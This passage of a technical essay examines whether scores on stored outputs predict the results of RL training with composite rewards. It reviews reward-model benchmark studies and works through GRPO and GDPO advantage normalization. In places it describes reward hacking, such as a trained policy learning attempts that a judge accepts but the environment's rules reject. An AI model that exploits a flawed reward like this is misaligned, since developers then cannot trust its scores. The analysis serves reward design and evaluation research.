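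This kind of search is harder to use with a typical composite reward. REFORM scores unfinished answers. A reward model can do this, but a checker that compares the final number with a reference answer can't score an answer until it is finished. The developer could instead generate many complete outputs with unusual prompts, such as an instruction to earn a high score without solving the task, and read the ones with the highest reward.

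A bad output with a high reward matters only if training is likely to reach it, and the tilting formula gives a rough way to judge that. At L = 2, a blank reply with a starting probability of 0.001 makes up half of the optimal policy's outputs when β is about 0.07. If its starting probability were e⁻¹⁰⁰, β would have to fall to about 0.004. A developer can tell these cases apart by calculating the starting model's probability for any text that the search finds. The probability of one exact text can be misleadingly low, though, because thousands of slightly different texts may exploit the same flaw, and their probabilities add up. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their search may be unable to generate every possible failure.

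## Do scores on stored outputs rank the trained models correctly?

Best-of-n selection, tilting and previews are all meant to predict what a trained model will do. Checking such a prediction requires scoring several rewards on the same stored outputs, training a model on each reward, and comparing the ranking from the stored outputs with the ranking of the trained models. No published study seems to have done this for the weights in a composite reward. Several teams have done it with whole reward models, and others have trained models under several weightings without re-scoring any outputs first. Their results are the best available evidence on how far to trust tests on stored outputs.

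### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark of stored outputs, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and then checked it against trained models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that automatic checks have marked right or wrong.

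For the training stage, the team used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models then each scored all of these responses. For each reward model, the team built DPO pairs, with the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a response of random rank as the rejected one, and trained a copy of Llama on them. The nine trained models differed only in which reward model had labelled the data. The team put them on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

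The best predictor of those votes was pairwise accuracy on the stored human preferences, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward is inaccurate. This is plausible, and a developer can easily do the same by reporting pairwise accuracy for each category along with the average.

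Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots that had written the stored answers, and measured how closely that ranking matched the human one. This measure had nearly zero correlation with the later votes. A reward can apparently get the averages right while misjudging many individual answers, and training uses its scores for individual answers.

The correlation of 0.77 is encouraging but imprecise. With only nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared a dozen measures over a dozen kinds of prompt, so the best correlation is probably too high, just as the best score among many weightings is. On the other hand, they chose reward models that were already popular and strong, which are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones.

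One reward model can change the correlation a lot in such a small sample. The team published each model's average accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one, and these averages correlate at about 0.6 with the Chatbot Arena scores. Without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

The trained models were also close together. Their Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1,172 to 1,216, so voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56 percent of the time. Llama scored 1,178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. InternLM2-20B picked correct answers more often than InternLM2-7B, a reward model from the same family (63 against 60 percent). But the model trained with InternLM2-20B scored 1,173, and the one trained with InternLM2-7B scored 1,204, a gap well outside the margin of error.

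The older benchmark RewardBench did worse. Its correlation was negative, meaning that reward models with higher scores tended to train models that people liked less. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the remaining differences in score may not have meant much. They also criticize benchmarks that create bad answers by altering good ones, because a policy in training makes different mistakes. The negative correlation weakens the case for ENCORE's entropy-based weights, since the main evidence for them was a three-point gain on RewardBench's safety tasks.

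DPO is an easier case for the test than online training. All 128,000 responses came from the starting model before training began, so the reward models never scored anything the trained models wrote. If a reward model would have given a high score to some strange output that Llama had not yet produced, that fault could affect training with PPO or GRPO but not the DPO data. Frick and colleagues say that PPO may be more prone to over-optimization, and that measures taken from best-of-k curves might be more useful with PPO, although they predicted less well than accuracy here.

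### Rewards that selected well but trained badly

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

The RewardBench 2 paper first compared benchmark scores with best-of-16 selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and 113 reward models each selected the answer they scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. The researchers had tried generating answers with stronger models, but too many of the 16 were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between.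 The same problem would affect a developer who stored outputs only for easy prompts.

Then they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 of the reward models, using a KL penalty, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, sound | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
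| Built on a Tulu model, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three that the team deliberately trained on reversed preferences, it is −0.72. Scores on stored outputs easily identified those three, but among the other 14, reward models with higher scores tended to produce worse trained models.

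Most of that negative correlation comes from the reward models built on Llama. They scored highest on the benchmark and were the best at picking among the 16 answers Tulu had written, but the three policies trained on their rewards with PPO scored only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. The PPO scores put the three reward models in exactly the reverse order of their best-of-16 scores. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They conclude that the reward model should be derived from the same model as the policy and trained on prompts like those used to train the policy.

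This is a serious problem for using best-of-n to predict the results of training. The 16 answers to each prompt came from the same model that PPO later trained, as the static procedure recommends, yet selection still favoured the wrong rewards. A developer replacing one reward model with another can't rely on a good best-of-n result alone.

The problem should be smaller when only the weights change, because any harm from the reward model's lineage affects every weighting that uses it, though perhaps not equally. A weighting that relies heavily on a reward model from another family could score better on the stored outputs than one that relies on rule-based checks, yet train a worse policy.

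The nine sound rewards built on Tulu models differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but the models they trained differ by only 1.2 points, and the two sets of scores are not clearly related. Once a reward was reasonably good, making it more accurate on stored outputs did not help PPO. Malik and colleagues describe benchmark accuracy as necessary for good training but not sufficient. The 12 rewards built on Tulu with matching prompts fit the claim that it is necessary, since every reward that scored below 45 percent trained a worse model than every reward that scored above it.

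### Policy regret

A raw score after training partly reflects how much the starting model could improve. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measure the outcome in a way that allows for this. They divide the regret, the shortfall from the best available policy, by the gap between the best and worst policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model. With J(π) as the average true reward of policy π, this policy regret is

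$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

It is 0 if training found the best available policy and 1 if it found the worst. Nobody can compute the maximum or minimum for a language model, so in practice the team trained a second policy, π*, directly on the true reward with the same settings and calculated

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

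This is the share of the possible gain that training on the imperfect reward achieved. If training on the true reward raises the average from 2 to 6, and training on the imperfect one raises it from 2 to 5, the share is 0.75.

The calculation needs a true reward, which nobody has for human preferences, so Wen and colleagues made substitutes. They trained ten reward models on the same data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. They measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench and optimized a Llama 3 8B policy by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty.

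| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average of 1/rank for the policy trained on the most accurate reward | 0.63 | 0.52 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.47 means that the more accurate of two rewards trained the better policy about 73 percent of the time. For best-of-n, the figure is 83 percent. The last row would be 1 if the most accurate reward always trained the best policy, and about 0.31 if the developer picked one of the nine at random. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems slightly harsh, since choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing. Still, a developer who relies on accuracy will often choose the wrong reward.

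They also tried several ways of building the stored sample. Some of their results are useful for anyone who plans to re-score outputs:

- Responses from the starting model were not clearly better than responses from other models. With PPO, they gave a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other models and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mix. With best-of-n, they gave the lowest correlation of the five.
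- For PPO, the most informative pairs set one of the best responses against a middling one. For best-of-n, they set a middling response against a poor one. PPO moved the policy further, so mistakes among the best responses mattered more.
- Five responses per prompt predicted PPO results slightly better than two, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.64. When the total number of responses was fixed, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. With PPO and a fixed budget for human comparisons, it made little difference.

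The second result supports checking a reward mainly on its favourite outputs, at least before a PPO run.

The experiment reversed labels at random, which makes a reward noisier without biasing it in any particular direction. A composite reward that gives too much weight to brevity, by contrast, is biased the same way on every prompt, so a policy can exploit it everywhere. Wen and colleagues found that even with random noise, rewards with similar accuracy could behave very differently as optimization continued. Under stronger best-of-n selection, quality hardly fell with one choice of true reward, but with another it fell for nearly all of the imperfect rewards.

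### A robot that stacks cups

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested rewards for robot arms on recordings and then trained with them in the real world. The researchers started with Robometer, a model that estimates from video how far a robot has progressed in a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained four adapted versions, each on failures from a different source, such as videos of people failing at the task or attempts in a simulator. They tested the original and all four adapted versions on 250 recorded attempts that people had given partial credit.

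They then used each version of the reward to train a separate robot policy for each of three tasks: taking the lid off a pot, pouring out a cup and stacking cups. The robot made 20 attempts with each of the 15 trained policies. The robot's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward ranked the recordings, and 0.24 with how well the reward distinguished successes from failures. Neither correlation is statistically significant.

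Testing on the recordings did identify the one reward that made the robot much worse. In the cup-stacking task, training with the unadapted Robometer cut the success rate from 45 to 5 percent. This reward predicted about 50 percent progress before the robot had moved anything, probably because some cups were already stacked. It scored poorly on both measures on the recordings, so a developer could have rejected it without using the robot. Among the other rewards, a higher score did not reliably mean a better robot. For example, the version adapted in simulation scored a failed pouring attempt almost as inaccurately as the unadapted version did, but training with it gave a success rate of 60 percent, compared with 35 percent for the unadapted version.

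These correlations may be too low for several reasons. A success rate of 60 percent measured on 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 points, which would hide many real differences. The recordings came from two other robot policies, not the one in training. The team had also used the recordings to decide how much data to use when adapting each version, so the weak versions never reached the robot. The training reward also included a human judgment of whether each attempt succeeded, which would have corrected some of Robometer's mistakes. The study is therefore only weak evidence that recordings can't be used to rank good rewards, though it is good evidence that they can be used to detect a broken one.

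### A composite fitted on stored attempts

The closest case to choosing weights on stored outputs comes from agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that gives each attempt seven scores from 0 to 100, including one for how much of the task the agent completed and one for how many unnecessary steps it took. A small regression model combines these into one number, as a weighted sum would, but more flexibly. Wan and colleagues constrained the model so that an improvement in any score can never lower the result.

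The team fitted two versions of the regression. The first was fitted to attempts labelled as successes or failures in three benchmarks, one of which the team had built. The second was fitted to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy at tasks from the training environments, labelled by those environments' own rules. The second version left out two of the seven scores because they describe the task and so hardly differ between attempts at the same task. The team finalised both versions before training began.

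They used each version to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model for operating computers, to edit presentations. The test success rate was 36.5 percent with the benchmark version, 38.8 percent with the other version, and 30.4 percent with the environment's rules alone. Repeated runs in this project varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The 2.3-point gap between the two versions could easily be chance. Their leads over the rule-based reward are more convincing, at about two and three standard errors respectively.

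Online training with a composite reward fitted entirely on stored attempts produced a good policy, and whether those attempts came from the starting model made no clear difference. But this result covers only one model in one application, and the team did not also train with a poorly fitted composite to see whether the stored attempts would have revealed the problem.

Wan and colleagues also compared their judge, SeekJudge, with CUAJudge and OS-Themis. On three sets of stored attempts, SeekJudge came first, CUAJudge second and OS-Themis third. The models trained with each judge ranked in the same order, with average test success rates of 29.8 percent for SeekJudge, 24.8 percent for CUAJudge and 24.1 percent for OS-Themis across two starting models and three applications. However, CUAJudge's lead over OS-Themis, which was clear on stored attempts, was smaller than the margin of error after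 training.

One possible reason is that CUAJudge went from passing fewer attempts than the environment's rules to passing more as training progressed. In the training logs for one of the starting models, its pass rate was 7 points below that of the rules at first and 18 points above it after 75 steps. The policy had learned to produce attempts that CUAJudge accepted but the rules did not, so CUAJudge was wrong about them if the rules were right. A developer who tested CUAJudge only on the starting model's attempts would have worried that it was too strict. OS-Themis passed fewer attempts than the rules throughout, and the gap hardly changed.

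### Models trained under several weightings

In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model under four fixed weightings of a reward that combines format, accuracy and brevity. The model writes out its evidence and reasoning, then identifies the moment in a video that matches a description. An answer counts as accurate here if its time segment and the correct one overlap for at least half of the total time the two cover.

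| Weights (format, accuracy, brevity) | Accurate answers (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1 | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9 | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6 | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8 | 468 |

The weights clearly matter. Accuracy varies by 5 points and length by a factor of 2.5, while repeated runs of the same weighting differed by only about 0.3 points in accuracy and 14 tokens in length. (Li and colleagues present the table as a test of the ratio of brevity to accuracy, but the third weighting also doubles the weight on format relative to accuracy, so it isn't a perfectly clean comparison.)

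The team did not re-score any stored outputs. If it had, the test would have correctly predicted that outputs get shorter as the brevity weight rises, but it would probably have been wrong about accuracy. The accuracy component measures the same overlap as the final test, so adding a brevity term would normally make the reward agree less well with the labels, and the first weighting would look best. In training, however, a moderate brevity weight gave slightly more accurate answers and used about 250 fewer tokens. According to Li and colleagues, a weak length penalty lets the model list redundant evidence, such as a separate event for every second of the video. Labels on stored outputs can be used to tell which output is better, but not whether a habit of writing less will help the model learn.

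The team's own method gave the best result, 43.4 percent accuracy at 579 tokens. It recalculates the weights for every group of outputs during training, so a developer who re-scores stored outputs under fixed weights would never find this method.

Wan and colleagues made a smaller comparison. Their full reward adds an average score for the agent's individual steps to the score for the whole attempt. The presentation-editing model reached 33.6 percent on the test tasks with a weight of 0 on the steps and 38.8 percent with a weight of 2. The difference is nearly two standard errors, so the weight probably affected the result.

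A larger study found an effect that re-scoring could not have predicted. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into formal diagrams. Their reward combines three scores, which measure whether the diagram follows the rules of the notation, whether it is easy to read, and whether it matches the description. They trained 48 configurations, combining two models, six rewards, two starting points (the original model or one already trained on examples), and the use or absence of a grammar that restricts the output.

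Weighting the three scores equally worked best. Putting extra weight on one of them did not improve that score, and sometimes the model collapsed into producing a narrow range of poor diagrams.

Re-scoring a fixed set of outputs can never predict this. Write each output's reward as s + wc, where c is the component that the developer wants to emphasize, w its weight and s everything else. Suppose that output a ranks first at weight w, and output b ranks first at a higher weight w′. Then

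$$s_a + w\,c_a \ge s_b + w\,c_b \quad\text{and}\quad s_b + w'c_b \ge s_a + w'c_a$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (w′ − w)(c_b − c_a) ≥ 0, so c_b is at least as large as c_a. Raising a component's weight therefore never lowers the top-ranked output's score on that component. It also never lowers the component's average under a tilted policy, which increases with w at a rate equal to the variance of c divided by β. Whatever the stored outputs, a developer using either estimate will predict that giving a score more weight raises it or leaves it unchanged, provided the other weights keep their proportions.

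The way the reward ranked outputs therefore probably did not cause the failures. An ideal optimizer would have raised the emphasized score, at least on the training prompts, so something else in the training process must have gone wrong. This supports using re-scoring to check which outputs a weighting favors, but not to predict the results of training.

Rombach and colleagues also gave outputs that aren't valid diagrams a score of zero in some rewards and a negative score in others. If valid diagrams score above zero, both versions rank every valid diagram above every invalid one, so a test of pairwise accuracy can't distinguish them. Of the two models trained, Llama 3.1 8B showed no measurable difference between the versions, but for Qwen 2.5 14B the negative score reduced the risk that the model would settle on a single template.

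### What a direct test would need

To test the choice of weights directly, a team would re-score one stored sample under a range of weightings, train a separate model under each, and correlate the predictions from the stored sample with the trained models' results. Ten weightings would probably be too few. If the true correlation is 0.6, they would typically give a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero, while twenty would give one from about 0.2 to 0.8. At the 26 hours per run that the heart-disease project needed, twenty runs would take about 22 days on one GPU. A university group could manage that, so computing time alone doesn't explain why nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

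Noise between runs would also limit the result. If the weightings' true effects vary with standard deviation σ, and repeated runs of the same weighting vary with standard deviation τ, even a perfect prediction has a correlation of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

with the measured results. When both are 2 points, the limit is 0.71. In the video study, τ was so much smaller than σ that the limit would be close to 1. The team would therefore need to repeat at least some runs to know how to read a low correlation.

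Rombach and colleagues' design includes another way to check this. Two of their six rewards are mathematically the same but use different code, so any difference between the models they train must come from chance or from the implementation. A sweep over weightings could include such a pair with little extra work. Both rewards would give the stored outputs identical scores, and the gap between the two trained models would show how large a difference must be before it is worth attributing to the weights.

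Until someone runs this experiment, developers have to reason from tests of whole reward models, which are an imperfect comparison. Candidate weightings share their components, so they avoid the lineage mismatch that disrupted the PPO results in RewardBench 2. But they may be closer in quality than nine reward models from different teams, and the tests on whole reward models were least reliable when the candidates were all fairly good. Stored outputs are probably most useful for comparing weightings that are far apart, such as brevity weights of 1 and 4 in the video study, and are unlikely to settle a choice between 1 and 1.2.

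## Do the weights act in training as they do in the test?

A re-scoring test reports each output's composite reward, but GRPO updates the policy using advantages, which it calculates by comparing each reward with the others for the same prompt and rescaling the differences. A component can therefore have far more or far less influence in training than its weight suggests. A developer can see much of this effect before training by also calculating advantages for the stored outputs.

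### From weights to influence

GRPO's advantage is an output's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by ten, so only the ratio between the weights affects the advantages. For example, weights of 1 and 2 give the same advantages as weights of 10 and 20.

The ratio still doesn't show how much each component contributes. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of component k within the group, σ_R that of the composite reward, and z_ik the number of standard deviations by which output i's score on component k lies above the group's average. The reward minus the group's mean is then the sum of w_k σ_k z_ik over the components, so the advantage of output i is

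$$\hat A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\; z_{ik}$$

σ_R is the same for every component, so a component's relative influence depends on its effective weight, w_k σ_k, which is its nominal weight times its spread within the group.

In the four-output example at L = 2, the effective weights are 0.5 for correctness and 0.22 (2 × 0.11) for brevity, so brevity has less than half the influence of correctness despite having twice the nominal weight. The two have equal influence at L ≈ 4.5.

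Components on different scales make the gap larger. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a three-component example in which the third component's variance is 91 percent of the total that sets GRPO's denominator.

Correlated components also strengthen each other. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, using a reward with up to four components. Three of these were zero unless the call earned a positive accuracy score. The researchers estimate that if all four were standardized across the batch and added with the chosen weights, correlations between them would account for 57 percent of the sum's variance.

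A low effective weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Olaleye and colleagues point out that GRPO follows the weighted sum the developer chose, because it sums the rewards before normalizing them. At L = 2, a gain of 0.1 in brevity is still worth as much as a gain of 0.2 in correctness on the same prompt. Brevity has little influence because the outputs differ little in brevity. The problem arises across prompts, because GRPO divides by a different standard deviation for each one.

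### When every output is correct

Suppose all four outputs to an easy prompt are correct, with brevity scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Their rewards are 1 + L × brevity. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes L, so the advantages are −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and −1.34 for every positive L. The shortest answer's advantage of 1.34 is larger than the 1.10 that B, which was both correct and brief, gets in the original group at L = 2.

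The same happens when every output is wrong, so hard prompts push the policy towards shorter wrong answers. Making L very small barely reduces this effect. Most implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but with the 10⁻⁴ that Olaleye and colleagues use, these advantages would fall by only about half even at L = 0.001.

How often correctness drops out depends on the success rate p and the group size N. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both right and wrong outputs:

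$$1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$$

With eight outputs per prompt, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99 percent at a success rate of 0.5, 57 percent at 0.9 and 34 percent at 0.95. In the remaining groups, the advantage depends only on brevity.

The table shows the effect on a batch of three prompts with four outputs each. The first prompt has outputs A to D, the second has four correct outputs and the third has four wrong ones. Each prompt has the same set of four brevity scores. For each component, the table gives its correlation with the advantage across the batch, after subtracting the component's average for each prompt.

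| L | Correctness, GRPO | Brevity, GRPO | Correctness, no division | Brevity, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Cutting L by a factor of ten hardly changes what GRPO rewards in this batch, but removing the brevity term changes it completely. If the trainer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, the weight acts much as a developer would expect.

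### What to calculate from stored outputs

Ranking outputs by reward would miss this, since all four outputs to the easy prompt are right and no pair is in the wrong order. To find it, the developer has to process the stored rewards in the same way as the trainer:

1. Group the outputs by prompt, using the group size planned for training. At a success rate of 0.9, 34 percent of groups of four contain both right and wrong outputs, compared with 81 percent of groups of 16, so a file with fewer outputs per prompt gives misleading figures.
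2. Apply every gate, length penalty and cap before combining the scores.
3. Calculate the advantages with the trainer's own formula, including the small constant in the denominator and any rule that discards groups.
4. Apply any limit on the size of the advantages. If the trainer averages its loss over the tokens of each output, divide each advantage by the output's length too, because a token in a 2,000-token answer then gets a tenth of the push of a token in a 200-token answer with the same advantage.

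Stored outputs can't reproduce the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which depends on how far an update has already moved the policy. Clipping does nothing at the first update on each batch, because the policy hasn't moved yet. Olaleye and colleagues used each batch for a single update, so clipping had no effect in their runs.

Three kinds of figure are then worth reporting for each weighting:

- the spread of each component within a prompt, multiplied by its weight;
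- the share of groups in which all rewards tie, and the share in which correctness ties but the reward does not;
- the correlation of each component, and of the target-quality labels, with the advantage.

The first two shares can be computed without labels from outside the reward. The pass/fail reward in the heart-disease project, which gave almost every answer zero, would fail on the share of tied groups alone. The second share matters more for a composite reward, because a brevity term can break almost all the ties without adding any information about correctness.

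The normalization also changes the tilted estimates described earlier. If the standard deviation σ_R stays fixed, GRPO with a KL penalty maximizes the average of R/σ_R minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy then weights each output by e^(R/(βσ_R)), so the tilting formula should use βσ_R instead of β. For the four outputs at L = 2, a nominal β of 0.1 becomes about 0.055. On the easy prompt, it becomes about 0.022, so the policy can move further toward shorter outputs. These figures are rough because σ_R changes as the policy changes.

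### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Spread affects the speed of learning as well as its direction. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the reward over a policy's outputs to one prompt, and average it over prompts. They prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as this average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer.

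Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward scores outputs, because it depends only on their order. A reward could rank three outputs correctly while scoring them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. A policy trained by gradient steps learns very slowly from such small differences. Best-of-n selection would not reveal the problem either, because it picks the best output whenever the ranking is correct.

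To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained five weaker ones on its rankings. They varied the share of training pairs that came from the starting model, Pythia-2.8B, and took the rest from a public dataset. They also made a slow version of the true reward by multiplying it by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of outputs for each prompt. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

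| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the starting model's outputs (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the starting model's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained only on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The shrunken reward raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the weaker reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of output) had the highest correlation, 0.94.

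These correlations come from only a few rewards, and they were much weaker in other versions of the experiment. With a smaller Pythia model, the correlation for variance was 0.41, and when that model was prepared differently, it was 0.26. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward, the true reward levels off sooner and can start to fall.

The best reward also depends on the starting model. Suppose a reward gives 1 to one particular kind of answer and 0 to everything else. A starting model that writes that answer a third of the time produces high reward variance, so training can proceed, but one that almost never writes it scores 0 on nearly every output and has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and different starting models did best with different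 rewards. One reward model produced the highest variance for every starting model and the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. Malik and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on which policy it trains. A developer should therefore measure variance on outputs from the model that will be trained, even if another model's outputs are just as good for measuring accuracy.

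The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo nearly all of the artificial shrinking because the division cancels a constant factor. But the division can't restore missing information. If the rewards in a group are nearly equal, it magnifies whatever separates them, which may be the reward model's noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a learned model, but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

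The division scales every component of a composite reward by the same number, so it doesn't give a component with a small spread more influence relative to the others. An accurate safety score that ranges from 0.50 to 0.52 will have little influence beside a format check that is often 0 and often 1. The model will probably learn the format first.

### Normalizing each component separately

To remedy this, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) standardizes each component within the group, multiplies the results by the weights, adds them, and normalizes the sum across the whole batch. A component's spread on a given prompt then no longer affects its influence there, unless the spread is zero. In the three-prompt example, reducing L from 2 to 0.2 cuts brevity's correlation with the advantage from 0.96 to 0.33.

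Weights chosen for GRPO do not carry over to GDPO. For A to D at L = 2, the advantages before the final normalization are 0.11 for A, 1.89 for B, 1.68 for C and −3.68 for D. C is wrong but ranks well above A, although the same weights put all four in the right order under GRPO. In this group, L = 2 under GDPO acts like L ≈ 8.9 under GRPO. A developer who plans to use GDPO should therefore rank outputs by these summed advantages, because the plain composite reward is a different objective.

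Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on calling software tools. The reward had a correctness component, scored from −3 to 3, and a format component, scored 0 or 1. The table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0.0 |
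| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The model trained without the division never learned the format, which the effective weights may explain. Correctness can vary six times as much as format, and without the division, a group whose outputs differ only in format gives a small update. The result with learned reward models was the opposite, so dropping the division isn't a safe default for composite rewards.

The mathematics results only partly support the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO". Liu and colleagues trained three models to give correct answers within 4,000 tokens and tested them on five benchmarks. With GDPO, fewer answers exceeded the limit in all 15 comparisons, but accuracy was higher in only ten and tied in one. On AIME, a hard competition, all three models were less accurate after either kind of training than before it. For example, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter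 model fell from 55.4 percent to 50.2 percent with GRPO and 53.1 percent with GDPO.

One of Liu and colleagues' arguments for GDPO also fails in a case they use to support it. With equal weights, if three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, all three totals are 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites, so they cancel and GDPO gives no signal either. GDPO can separate outputs with equal totals only when the components have different spreads.

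Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Groups in which length alone sets the advantage could help explain the small effect for GRPO, but not for GDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute it to staying under the length limit being easier to learn than answering correctly. In their training curves for a smaller model, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps. In the video-reasoning sweep, by contrast, the brevity weight changed length a great deal, perhaps because that reward kept favouring shorter outputs.

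Changing the form of the length reward worked better than changing its weight. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while over-length answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Lowering the length weight then steadily increased the number of long answers, as it should. Requiring correctness stops length from affecting the advantage in groups where every answer is wrong, because all of them score zero. Length still decides the advantage when every answer is correct, but it can do less harm there. A developer can test this condition on stored outputs by setting the length column to zero for wrong answers and recalculating the advantages.

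Olaleye and colleagues also removed the correlations between components. Their method earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four components, but accuracy on new questions was no better, and slightly lower with four. The correction can turn a component's positive weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens once the correlation between the two components exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where correctness and format were almost identical, the model learned to break the format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A developer can check for this in advance, because the condition depends only on the weights and the correlation.

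*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the size of rewards. It gives the highest-ranked output an advantage of 2, the lowest −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. In the four-output example, every L between 0 and 5 would then produce the same update, and C would always get a negative advantage. Pairwise order would therefore capture everything about the reward that this algorithm uses. Choi and colleagues report faster progress than GRPO on tasks such as summarization. Some of that gain may come from larger advantages, since the average squared advantage in groups of eight is 1.7 times GRPO's. Ranking does not help with the easy prompt, where brevity still determines the whole order.

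### Why the measured spread goes out of date
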